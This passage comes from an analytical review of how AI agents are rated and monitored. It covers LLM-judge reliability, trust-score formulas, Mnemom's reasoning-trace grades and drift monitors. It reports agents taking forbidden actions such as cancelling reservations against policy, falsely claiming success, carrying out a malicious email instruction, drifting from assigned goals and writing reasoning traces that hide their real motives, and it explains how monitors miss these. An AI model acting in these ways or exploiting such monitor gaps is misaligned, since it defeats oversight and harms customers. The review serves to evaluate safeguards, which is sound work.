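Customers can change the weights. A customer who sets the other three weights to 0 gets a score that depends only on monitoring, which is roughly what the announcement describes. But a higher weight on monitoring also increases the advantage of having no monitoring data. With a weight of 8, the refund agent with a 60% pass rate drops to 71, while the same agent without monitoring data stays at 100.

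Collibra also shows monitoring gaps outside the score. Its dashboard counts the agents that lack sufficient evaluations. Collibra's *Quality tab on AI Agent and AI Agent Version asset pages* describes a view, for Databricks agents only, that shows each judge's daily pass rate next to the number of days since the last assessment for the AIUC-1 certificate. A careful manager would notice the gap there, but the score could show it too. At equal weights, an unmonitored agent with perfect records could belong anywhere from 75 to 100, and Collibra could display that range instead of 100.

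The best defence of the score is that it is meant for internal governance. Collibra's *Turn AI activity into measurable business oversight* calls it "a governance score", and Collibra's *Operational trust for AI agents* separates governance signals, which reflect what a company knows about an agent, from operational signals, which reflect what the agent does. Collibra warns customers not to push agents through lifecycle stages early to inflate the score. A company with 500 agents needs to find the ones with no owner, and the score is useful for that. But the announcement describes the score as a measure of behaviour, and a manager who has read only the announcement could easily take 100 to mean the agent has been behaving well.

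### How much a judge's verdict is worth

Even where a pass does come from an LLM judge, its value depends on how often the judge is right. Raw agreement with an expert can be misleading. If 90% of an agent's replies are fine, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time and never catches a fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

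Chance-corrected agreement is 0 for a judge that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every one.

Judges can agree closely with humans when they have a good marking scheme. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge using rubrics agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions about one model's work on 50 tasks, with a kappa of about 0.90. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how agents respond to a security breach. An expert graded ten runs at each of 60 checkpoints, using the same rubric as the judges but without seeing their marks. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter.

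The results are much worse when a polite conversation ends in a forbidden action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) covers 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations from the benchmark tau2-bench. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent changed the database against policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document.

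A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the episodes the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 without a model by checking whether the database changed when, and only when, the task called for it. The rule relies on the benchmark's answer key, which a company running a live agent doesn't have. But a company can write some rules of its own, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, and check the payment log against them.

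*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) offers an explanation, which is that judges tend to take an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it did the job. On AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write no closing message, the best judge scored only 0.54 at telling false claims of success from true ones, where 0.5 is chance. Judges there treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success instead. A judge that reads only what the agent writes, whether a closing message or a reasoning trace, can't confirm that the money moved.

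Some of the failures come from how companies use judges. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of test conversations. In a batch of 100, it flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or order confirmation, but its rubric had no category for them, and 113 ended up under "brand voice".

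The gate did not use those scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Collibra's pass on Bedrock and Gemini is a similar test and would miss the same defects.

A buyer who knows what share of defects a judge catches can correct the reported defect rate. If the judge raises no false alarms, the true rate is the reported rate divided by that share. If such a judge catches 22% of defects and reports a 3% defect rate, the true rate is about 14%. This correction lowers the pass rate from 97% to 86%, but with perfect records and equal weights, it lowers the trust score in Collibra's formula by less than 3 points. If the judge reports no defects, as in the batch of 100, Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction can't recover the true rate.

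### Whether the judge changes its mind or favours its own model

Repeatability varies a lot with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly across 29 tasks. Verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and 28% of questions had a flip rate above 20%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce this kind of noise, but it would hardly help with Im's judge, which passed forbidden actions very consistently.

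Judges may also favour answers from their own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this bias in medical evaluations even after accounting for the order of answers and for judges that score generously. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is a poor remedy. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure about hard questions. The judges in SecRespond showed little self-preference. A buyer can avoid most of this dispute by using a judge from a different model family.

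Judges' bias toward longer answers has mostly gone away. Studies from 2023 found a strong bias, but *Reliability without Validity* found an effect close to zero for all 21 models. Many of its judges were highly repeatable but had severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers affected the verdict.

### When a recorded pass holds up

A correct grader can still give too much credit. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, audited passes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that mostly uses fixed grading scripts. They ran five agent configurations on 108 tasks, with base models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the results through four checks:

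- They ran the benchmark's grader again on the saved output to see whether it confirmed the pass.
- They traced the values in the answer to find out whether the agent had computed them, copied them or made them up.
- They compared the agent's claim of success with the regraded result.
- They ran the task five more times to see whether the result stayed in the same band of pass, partial or fail.

Running tasks repeatedly is expensive, so the final count covers only the 50 tasks that the researchers repeated under all five configurations. Those tasks had 84 recorded passes, of which only 19 met all four checks (22.6%, 95% confidence interval 15.0% to 32.6%). Claude Opus 5 was the best configuration, with 8 of its 20 passes meeting all four. Only 2 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 passes did, mostly because the researchers couldn't trace its answers to any computation.

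Not all of the other 65 passes were wrong, since a pass also fails the audit if its grader can't be rerun offline. Leaving out those tasks raises the share of passes that survive only to 25.7%. Instability is hard to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25.3% of tasks in one set of repeats and on 46.0% in another. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes survived. A language model judges part of the audit, but regrading and repetition, the two checks decided by fixed rules, rejected 50 of the 84 passes on their own.

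Sediqin and colleagues refuse to average the four checks, and their data supports that choice. Of the 84 passes, 50 cleared the first check, 53 the second, 77 the third and 64 the fourth. The average clearance rate is 73%, more than three times the share that cleared all four, and a vendor could publish either figure from the same audit.

### Averages, caps and zeros

Two open-source projects, AgentAudit and AgentTrust, are designed to keep good results from hiding a serious failure. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, built during an internship programme at India's IT ministry, that combines ten scores into a total, with weights from 6% to 15%. If the score for security, faithfulness to tool output or execution integrity is 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30.

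Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an experimental tool that compares an agent's behaviour with the abilities it declares. To test a weather agent, it sends ordinary weather questions, unrelated requests, and questions just outside the agent's declared abilities, such as one about last winter's snowfall. An LLM judge rates the replies, and AgentTrust checks the log to see what the agent did. If the agent calls an undeclared tool in any test, its whole score drops to zero.

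| Rule | Score after one total failure, with everything else perfect |
|---|---|
| Collibra's average for an agent version, equal weights | 75 |
| AgentAudit, failure in one of the three capped areas | 30 |
| AgentAudit, failure in any other area | 85 to 92 |
| AgentTrust, undeclared tool call | 0 |

A plain average hides which factor failed and how badly. A refund agent with a 0% pass rate and one with no owner, description or link to a business use both score 75. The first may be losing money every hour, while the second needs someone to fill in the missing information.

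AgentAudit's cap handles some severe failures but depends on a sharp threshold. With everything else perfect, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while a score of 29.9 gives a total of 30. An LLM judge could easily move a score by a tenth of a point. The cap can also miss a weakness within an area it covers, because security is an average over six kinds of attack. An agent that gave in to every jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules) and resisted everything else could get 80 for security and 98.4 overall.

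Nag and colleagues average again when they combine tasks. GPT-5 hit the cap of 30 on two of nine tasks, an email attack and a jailbreak, and still averaged 80.6. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 even though AgentAudit classed its behaviour as "Unsafe_Compliance", the label for understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out anyway. GPT-5 scored 30 for avoiding the same attack through incompetence. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every model, and each model had one attempt per task, so these results are better for testing the formula than for ranking the models.

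AgentTrust gives the same zero to an agent that checked a calendar with an undeclared tool as to one that moved money with an undeclared tool. An agent that misuses a declared tool loses only half the points on that test, so one with a declared payment tool could pay someone it shouldn't and keep the other half. The chance of a zero also rises with the number of tests. An agent that makes an undeclared call in 1% of tests has about a 10% chance of a zero after 10 tests and a 63% chance after 100.

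Assigning the zero also requires access to the agent's logs. If only the agent's inputs and outputs are visible, Red Hat relies on the judge's rating of the agent's replies and misses any undeclared call. Like Collibra's formula, this favours an agent that nobody can observe. Red Hat acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses, and that rarely used tools make normal behaviour harder to establish.

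Requiring a pass on every check, as Sediqin and colleagues do, also has a drawback. A good agent with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass all ten only about 60% of the time, so a rater could make any agent look bad by adding checks. Sediqin and colleagues therefore also report the result of each check, which is useful because different failures need different remedies. An unstable agent may need a human to approve its refunds, while an agent that falsely reports success needs an automatic check against the payment record.

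## A bond-style rating computed from an agent's reasoning

Mnemom grades an agent on the reasoning it writes out while it works. A second model compares this reasoning trace with a list of rules, and Mnemom combines the results into a public letter grade modelled on bond ratings. Reading the trace can reveal problems that don't appear in the final message. For example, a support agent might close a ticket politely after reasoning that it could skip the identity check.

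### From a list of rules to a letter

The company running the agent first writes an "alignment card", a file listing what the agent may do, what it may not do and which values it should follow. In *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Garden gives the example of a support agent that may read tickets, draft replies and pass cases to a human. It may not open payment data or issue refunds, and it must escalate billing requests over 500. Its values are accuracy, empathy and privacy.

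Mnemom's gateway sits between the agent and its base model. It passes each response to the agent as it arrives and keeps a copy for analysis. According to Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), the judging model can be a small one such as Claude Haiku. It reads a summary of the card, the reasoning trace and the agent's recent verdicts, then lists any concerns. Fixed rules turn the list into a verdict of "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation", and Mnemom stores the result as a checkpoint.

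The verdict can come too late to stop an action. Garden advertises that the gateway adds no delay, but the analysis takes about two seconds, and a payment tool can send a refund in less time. An operator can avoid this problem by making the agent wait for a "clear" before it acts, as Mnemom's sample code does, but this delays the agent. The operator also chooses whether the gateway responds to a violation by logging it, adding corrective guidance or blocking the agent.

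Checkpoints contribute to a score from 0 to 1,000. Garden gives five weights: 40% for the integrity ratio, 20% for compliance, 20% for drift stability, 10% for the completeness of the traces and 10% for coherence. Coherence apparently concerns how well the agent's values fit with those of other agents.

A single violation hardly affects the largest component, the integrity ratio, which is worth 40 of 100 points. Suppose this ratio is the share of checkpoints without a violation, and an agent has one violation in 1,000 checkpoints. The ratio falls from 100% to 99.9%, which lowers the score by 0.04 points out of 100, or 0.4 points on Mnemom's scale. The drop is the same whether the agent sent the wrong person $5 or $50,000. For an agent with 10,000 checkpoints, the drop would be a tenth as large.

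The violation would also lower the compliance component, which could matter more. Garden describes this component as having "exponential decay", so recent violations presumably count more than old ones, but gives no rate. If the effect halved every 30 days, an eighth of it would remain after 90 days. The whole component is worth 200 of the 1,000 points, so the penalty for one violation could be anywhere from trivial to severe.

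These weights may be out of date. *Mnemom*, a software-registry entry updated in June 2026, describes the scoring method as a public file whose version number changes when the method does. A buyer should read the current file before relying on a grade. Grades originally ran from AAA to CCC, but Glama's *Mnemom*, a more recent directory entry, lists them from AAA to D, with NR for unrated agents.

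The same entry shows that Mnemom leaves a checkpoint out of the score if the trace has too little reasoning to analyse. If an agent has 1,000 checkpoints and Mnemom leaves out 400, the grade is based on the other 600. Mnemom reports how many it left out and why, so readers can see how much of the agent's work the grade covers. Collibra's formula can give an unmonitored agent 100 without showing that monitoring is missing.

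Owners can also keep a rating private. Mnemom describes this as rare, but owners of badly rated agents have the most reason to do it. If many of them did, the average grade in the public directory would be higher than the average across all the agents Mnemom rates.

### The operator writes the rules

Two shops could use the same refund agent with different cards, one forbidding refunds without human approval and the other allowing them. If each agent issued 100 refunds without approval, the first could collect 100 violations and the second none. The agent with the stricter card would get a worse grade, even though both behaved identically.

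This matters most to outsiders. A shop that receives an order from a customer's shopping agent might want to know whether the agent falsely claims that parcels went missing. If the agent's card doesn't mention false claims, the agent could make them and still comply with its card.

Hood (2026) warns of a similar problem in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*. Hood calls a score "reflexive" if it mainly reflects compliance with the rater's own policies, because others can then learn from it whether the rater trusts the agent, but not whether the agent behaves well. Many of the policies Mnemom uses come from the company whose agent it rates. A high grade is therefore evidence that the agent follows that company's instructions, which is reassuring only if the instructions are good.

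Mnemom limits the operator's freedom by merging the operator's card with rules set for the platform, the organisation and the team, and by offering a standard catalogue of about 25 values. Strict platform rules would make grades easier to compare. A company monitoring its own agents benefits from writing the card itself, because it knows better than Mnemom whether its support agent should issue refunds.

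### What the cryptography proves

Garden's argument for the product is that a customer can't tell whether an ordinary monitor applied its rules correctly or whether someone later deleted an awkward result. Mnemom answers this with four techniques:

- A digital signature on each checkpoint shows that Mnemom's gateway produced it.
- Each checkpoint includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, so editing or removing an old checkpoint breaks the chain.
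- A Merkle tree combines these fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one is left. Someone can then confirm that a checkpoint belongs to a log of 1,000 by checking about 10 hashes instead of the whole log.
- A zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm the result of a calculation without repeating it, shows that the verdict follows from the recorded concerns.

None of this shows that the judging model was right, and Garden acknowledges that "we don't prove LLM inference was correct". Proving that a language model ran correctly would take billions of processor cycles, compared with about 10,000 for the fixed rules that turn concerns into a verdict. Even that proof wouldn't show that the model's answer was true.

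Suppose a refund agent reasons that it will pay a customer whose story doesn't make sense, and the judge lists no concerns. The rules turn the empty list into "clear", the gateway signs it, and every check succeeds. The checks would also succeed if the judge made a false accusation. The proofs would catch someone at Mnemom who changed "violation" to "clear" for a valued customer. But in Im's airline and retail tests, the judge passed at least 10 of 11 forbidden actions without anyone tampering with its verdicts.

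Outsiders may also lack the material to check the judgment. The sample checkpoint in Mnemom's protocol contains a hash of the reasoning trace but not the trace. Leaving out the trace protects customer data, which traces often contain, but a merchant can't tell from the checkpoint alone whether the judge interpreted the trace correctly. If someone supplies the trace, the merchant can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the judge read.

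Mnemom claims that its score has "no central bureau" because anyone can verify the evidence. Anyone can check the log, but Mnemom runs the judge and sets the weights. The company also points out that public companies need an independent auditor to certify their accounts. Mnemom is at least a separate company from the agent's operator, but its proofs don't provide an independent check of its own judge.

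Garden presents the proofs as filling a gap that the AI Agent Index documented, but a signed log of reasoning would fill few of the Index's empty fields. Garden also describes the Index loosely, though the differences are minor. The post refers to "240 safety and transparency criteria", with no public information for 133. The 240 are eight safety fields for each of 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues counted 135 empty ones. Garden also gives 25 agents without safety evaluation results, where the paper has 26.

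### How much a reasoning trace reveals

A model's reasoning trace doesn't always include what led to its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A judge that read only the traces would have missed the reason for most of these answers.

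Traces are still worth reading. On hard tasks, a model often has to work through the steps in writing, so the important ones are more likely to appear in the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers, reported that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several leading labs, recommends reading traces as one safeguard among several, but warns that future training methods could make traces less informative.

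A clean trace is weak evidence that an agent behaved well, although an incriminating one can reveal a real problem. Mnemom's integrity ratio counts every clean trace as a full success, so an agent could earn all 400 points with traces that left out the real reasons for its actions.

The judge may not see the full trace either. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally gave outside developers a summary of their newest models' reasoning, while open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 showed all of it. One reason to withhold the full text is that competitors could use it to train their own models. But a judge that reads only a summary will miss any worrying reasoning the summarizer leaves out.

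Mnemom assigns each source of reasoning text a confidence value: 1.0 for Anthropic, 0.9 for OpenAI and Google, and 0.3 for a fallback that searches the response for text resembling reasoning. These values seem to reflect how reliably the software finds the text, and they don't measure whether the text is complete or explains the agent's action. Mnemom acknowledges that it can't analyse models that expose no reasoning, and that sophisticated attacks can fool its judge.

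### How many alarms would be real

Mnemom publishes figures on how often its system catches attacks. Garden (2026), in *Building a Live Adversarial Arena for AI Safety Testing*, describes 15 agents that attack the system around the clock. By March 2026 it had detected 91.8% of more than 3,200 attempts, and detection took 13.8 seconds on average. Detection rates for the six categories of attack ranged from 71.9% to 100%, and the rate for misleading reasoning was 87.7%.

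Mnemom built both the attackers and the defence. The overall rate rose from about 40% at launch to over 90% on the third day, but some of that improvement may come from practice against the same 15 attackers. The company tries to counter this by letting the attackers change their approach when the daily average passes 90%.

The post omits the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the judge flags harmless reasoning. Without it, the detection rate is little help in deciding how far to trust an alarm, because a judge that flagged every trace would detect 100% of attacks.

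Suppose one trace in 1,000 is bad, the judge catches 87.7% of the bad ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 traces, 100 are bad and the judge catches about 88. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good traces. That makes 1,087 alarms, of which about 8% are real. The result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
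|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 10 | 90% |

An 8% hit rate can be acceptable for an internal monitor. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, 1,087 alarms take about 91 hours, or roughly an hour for each bad trace found. That time is well spent if a bad trace can lead to a $50,000 loss, but not if the usual loss is a $20 refund.

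False alarms do more damage to a public grade. If every alarm counts as a violation and the false-alarm rate is 1%, an agent that never does anything wrong loses 0.40 points out of 100 through the integrity ratio, and an agent with one bad trace in 1,000 loses 0.43. If the first agent handles medical complaints, and its sensitive but harmless reasoning raises its false-alarm rate to 1.1%, it loses 0.44 points and ranks below the agent that misbehaves.

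Mnemom can also pause an agent automatically after a set number of violations in a row. If the number is three, the false-alarm rate is 1% and false alarms are independent, any three consecutive harmless traces have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a pause. Real false alarms probably cluster, because a judge that misclassifies an unusual task once is likely to do so again. The rule also wouldn't pause an agent after a single very harmful action.

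Mnemom could start measuring false alarms with its existing tools, which let users report both wrongful detections and missed ones. But users mostly check the alarms they receive, so the company would also need people to review a random sample of traces that the judge marked clear. It could then publish both error rates for ordinary work, where bad traces are rare, alongside the rates from its attack tests.

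### Credit scores have repayment records

In *Building Trust Systems for AI Agent Teams*, Garden compares Mnemom's ratings for single agents to FICO scores, which US lenders use to judge borrowers, and its ratings for teams of agents to Moody's bond ratings. Mnemom's letter grades also resemble bond ratings. But lenders can check credit scores against whether borrowers repaid, and investors can check bond ratings against decades of defaults.

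No agent rating provider appears to have published an equivalent record, so a buyer can't look up how often AAA agents cause incidents or how much more often BBB agents do.

Mnemom can't produce such a record from its own verdicts. A lender notices a default whether or not a rater predicted it, but a boundary violation enters the record only when Mnemom's judge detects it. Comparing grades with violations would therefore partly compare the judge's output with itself. The outcomes need to come from another source, such as reversed payments, customer complaints or insurance claims.

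The team ratings are even more circular. Their largest component, at 35%, is how consistently the agents' values have fitted together, and the members' individual ratings account for another 25%. A further 20% is "operational track record", which Garden defines as how often Mnemom's previous assessments rated the team low-risk. This is like a bond rater treating its own past good ratings of a company as evidence that the company pays its debts.

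Collecting a real record is possible. If 250 agents with the same grade run for a year (3,000 agent-months) without an incident, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate for that grade is below one incident per 1,000 agent-months. Ranking seven or eight grades would take more data, but Mnemom could begin by showing that its top grades have fewer incidents than its bottom ones.

Bond ratings also began without a long record. When Moody's started grading railroad bonds in 1909, nobody had decades of results to compare with its grades. Mnemom can fairly cite this in defence of a young product, but it doesn't justify presenting the product's grades as if the record already existed. Agents also change faster than railroads. If a developer switches base models twice a year, last year's results for AAA agents may describe software that nobody runs any more.

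### Two proposals for sharing scores

In AGTP-TRUST, Hood extends the credit comparison and invites bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to start scoring agents. The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF hasn't adopted, and Hood describes the version of 30 October 2026 as an early working draft with several placeholders.

Hood leaves the formula to each rater. Scores run from 0 (no trust) to 1 (maximum trust), with 0.5 as neutral, and new agents start between 0.4 and 0.6. Two raters may give the same agent different scores, and neither has to state an incident rate. A merchant who has learned from experience what one rater's 0.78 means can't assume another rater's 0.78 means the same.

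Some of Hood's advice would improve existing ratings. Raters should publish their methods, as Mnemom does, and give no weight to what agents claim about themselves. Hood also advises against a plain weighted average, because a very low score on something essential should pull down the total. Garden's five weights seem to produce such an average. An agent that scored zero for drift stability and full marks on everything else would still get 800 out of 1,000.

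Hood suggests that merchants ignore any score more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase, but lets raters refresh scores as rarely as every five minutes. A score refreshed every five minutes would be recent enough only a tenth of the time. Mnemom recalculates every six hours, so under the 30-second limit its scores would be valid for purchases for two minutes a day. Recalculating more often wouldn't help much if the agent had done nothing new.

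*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026) instead proposes that independent scanners, which the agent's operator is not allowed to run, compare the agent's behaviour with its own past. This avoids the problem of operators writing their own rules, but an agent that has always overcharged customers would look normal. Missing data counts against the agent. At the default settings, a perfect score falls below the threshold for a "trusted" agent after about six minutes without a new measurement, and is low enough for quarantine after about 15.

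NBTP is also an individual draft. It expired on 6 October 2026, apparently without a successor. A disclosure filed with the IETF (2026) lists Pelto's company, NirvanAI, as the holder of or applicant for a related patent.

The draft's most useful idea is the "calibration gap", Pelto's term for when nobody has validated a system's baseline against real data. Under the draft, a system with this gap would have to disclose it alongside every score and present the score as a sign of risk, not a verdict. Nobody could use the score as the sole reason to exclude an agent. Anyone claiming to identify specific threats would have to publish the data and method behind the claim. Mnemom isn't bound by these rules, but it already publishes a signed list of its product's known limitations, which would be a natural place to state that its grades have no published incident rates.

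## Monitors that report drift in an agent's behaviour

Mnemom bases a fifth of its rating on "drift stability", and several other companies sell drift monitoring as a separate product. They use "drift" to mean at least four kinds of change. A refund agent's wording could change, for example by including more apologies and no numbered steps. The agent could fail more often, for example by sending 4% of refunds to the wrong customer instead of 2%. It could start using tools or data it never used before, such as the payroll database. Or it could start pursuing a different goal, such as keeping customers quiet instead of paying valid claims.

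Any of these can happen without the others. An agent that sends more refunds to the wrong people may describe those refunds in the same words as before, so a monitor that checks only the wording will miss the problem.

### What four products compare

Agent Drift Detector, a beta product for business owners without technical staff, monitors the wording of an agent's replies. The owner supplies three to five examples of good replies, and the product scores each new reply against them from 0 to 100. Similarity of meaning counts for 40% of the score, overlap in keywords and facts for 35%, and following the same format for 25%. The product emails the owner when the score falls more than 15% below its baseline for the past seven days.

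AegentIQ, which Zypero Intellect sells to banks, insurers and retailers, comes closest to monitoring task success. It produces a behavioural risk rating that the company likens to a FICO score. But Zypero Intellect names no metric in its IBM directory listing, so it is unclear whether the rating counts failed tasks. Customers can also change the metrics and weights, so two banks could give the same agent different scores. Collibra's seven-day pass rate is a clearer example of this kind of monitor, though on some platforms a pass only means the software returned no error.

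Aurva watches what an agent connects to. Aurva's *Intent Drift* lists nine kinds of signal, including outside destinations, databases, files, commands and credentials. In its example, a payments agent opens a payroll database and contacts an unfamiliar destination at about the same time.

VaryOn's *Drift* describes a score intended to measure an agent's goal, based on how well the agent serves the person it works for rather than a hidden third party, such as a hotel chain that pays commission.

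| Product | What it watches | What it compares that with | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Drift Detector | Wording, facts and format of replies | Sample replies, then the score's own seven-day baseline | None found |
| AegentIQ | "Outputs and behaviour", with adjustable metrics | Earlier behaviour, over an unstated period | None found |
| Aurva | Destinations, data sources and other activity | What the same agent did while Aurva learned its habits | Artificial data, with no valid case of changed intent |
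| VaryOn | The agent's choices | The user's goals and a list of third-party interests | Error rates from simulations, without data or code |

### How a drift alert works

A basic monitor chooses a baseline period, computes a statistic for that period and a later one, and raises an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The monitor reports a change only if the new data would be very unlikely had nothing changed. Agent Drift Detector's 15% rule is cruder, because it doesn't account for how much an agent's scores normally vary. Owners can change the threshold to anywhere between 10% and 25%.

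A harmless change of tone can easily trigger the rule. Suppose a refund agent usually scores 85 for similarity, 80 for keywords and 85 for format, for an overall score of 83. The company then tells it to write more warmly and drop the numbered steps. If similarity falls to 66 and format to 60, the overall score falls to 69, a drop of almost 17%. The owner gets an alert even though every refund is still correct. Agent Drift Detector's sample alert includes "different phrasing and tone" among the reasons for a fall from 83 to 68. The owner can mark such an alert as a false positive, so it does little harm.

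A refund agent that was wrong from the start never triggers an alert, which is also a problem with Pelto's proposal to compare agents with their own past. If the agent scores 40 in the first week, the alert threshold is 34, and a score that stays at 40 never drops that far. Someone needs to compare a sample of its early refunds with the payment records before accepting that period as normal.

A rolling baseline also misses slow declines. If the score falls by 1% a day, it stays only about 4% below the previous week's average, and after 60 days it has lost 45% of its value without an alert. Zemidata's *agent drift monitoring* describes a monitor that avoids this by regularly running the same tests and comparing the results with a frozen baseline from day one. But a frozen baseline goes out of date whenever the company changes the agent on purpose, and mistakes the agent made on day one still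 count as normal.

### New tools and data

Aurva's approach is the best documented of the four. *Runtime Intent Drift*, a post by Mandal on the company's website, proposes a design and tests a prototype. For most kinds of signal, the baseline needs seven complete days and at least 20 events, spread over at least three different hours. If a customer hasn't switched on file logging, the monitor reports that file data is missing instead of treating the lack of file events as normal. New behaviour enters the baseline only after a person approves it, so an attacker can't make something look normal just by repeating it.

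For the test, Mandal generated 30 days of activity for six artificial workloads. The prototype learned from the first 70% of the data, and Mandal inserted labelled changes into the rest. A version that checked each signal separately detected 1 of 16 cases in which familiar actions appeared in a new combination, such as a known command contacting a known host for the first time. A version that also checked combinations detected all 16.

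The second version also did better overall. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the first. Both versions did poorly on some other changes, including unfamiliar programs and moderate spikes in volume. The test supports selling a monitor for unusual access, but real workloads may be much messier than generated ones.

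The test doesn't support a claim to detect changes in intent, because it contained no valid case of changed intent. Aurva advertises a way to "judge whether access still serves the agent's established purpose", but Mandal uses "intent" to mean behaviour the workload has consistently shown, and writes that "we cannot infer a workload's true intent". A refund agent could start approving false claims through its usual database and payment tool without contacting anything new.

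The proposed first version also ignores behaviour that stops, so an agent could quit calling the identity-check service without triggering an alert. Mandal's reason is sensible, since a missing call usually means the agent is idle or a service is down. But skipped checks are among the failures a refund business would most want to catch.

### Whose interests the agent serves

VaryOn compares an agent's choices with rankings that would suit third parties. If a travel agent recommends hotels in almost the order of the commission they pay, the two rankings have a high Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Despite the name, a high Drift score is good:

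Drift = 100 × (1 − ρ) × Q

Here ρ is the highest correlation with any third-party interest on VaryOn's list. Q is a weighted geometric mean of four other measures: how many outcomes fit the user's goals, how much gets lost when agents delegate work, how often people override the agent, and whether it follows the user's preferences or the platform's defaults. In VaryOn's example, a financial adviser has a Q of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.62 with commissions, so its score is 100 × (1 − 0.62) × 0.79, or about 30, which VaryOn labels "High Risk".

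Because this method uses the user's goals as its standard, it could catch an agent that was biased from its first day. But a correlation can arise without bias. If hotels pay a commission that is a percentage of the room price and the customers want luxury rooms, an unbiased agent will also favour the hotels that pay the most. A better test would offer the agent pairs of hotels that match in price and quality but pay different commissions.

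VaryOn's documents also give different versions of the formula. *Detecting Shadow Principals in AI Agent Systems* (2026) squares the term 1 − ρ. For a simulated travel agent with a base score of 83 and a correlation of 0.41, this gives 29, or "High Risk". Without the square, the same agent gets 49, or "Elevated". According to a later documentation page, also titled *Drift*, VaryOn is deliberately withholding the exact formulas, so a buyer can't tell which version is in use.

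The score also depends on the list of interests. If the list doesn't cover an agent's field, VaryOn typically replaces 1 − ρ with 0.8 and flags the analysis as limited. The financial adviser would then score 63 instead of 30, with no change in its behaviour.

In its own tests on simulated agents, VaryOn wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of unbiased agents and missed fewer than 8% of agents in which a hidden interest carried more than 20% of the weight. Others cannot check these figures because VaryOn published neither the simulated agents nor the results for each one.

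### Whether agents lose sight of their goals

Researchers have tested goal drift more openly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

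The main drift score is the share of the budget that went into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share with pressure. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when plainly instructed to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when plainly instructed to minimise emissions. Telling them firmly that the assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

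The models had more difficulty in another test, where they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64. Agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy new ones. Arike and colleagues found that the length of the history explained little of the drift, and they found some evidence that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions.

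These results support a monitor that compares an agent's actions with a written goal, especially after the goal changes, but they don't support monitoring the agent's tone. Arike and colleagues also warn that their test is too easy for comparing newer models.

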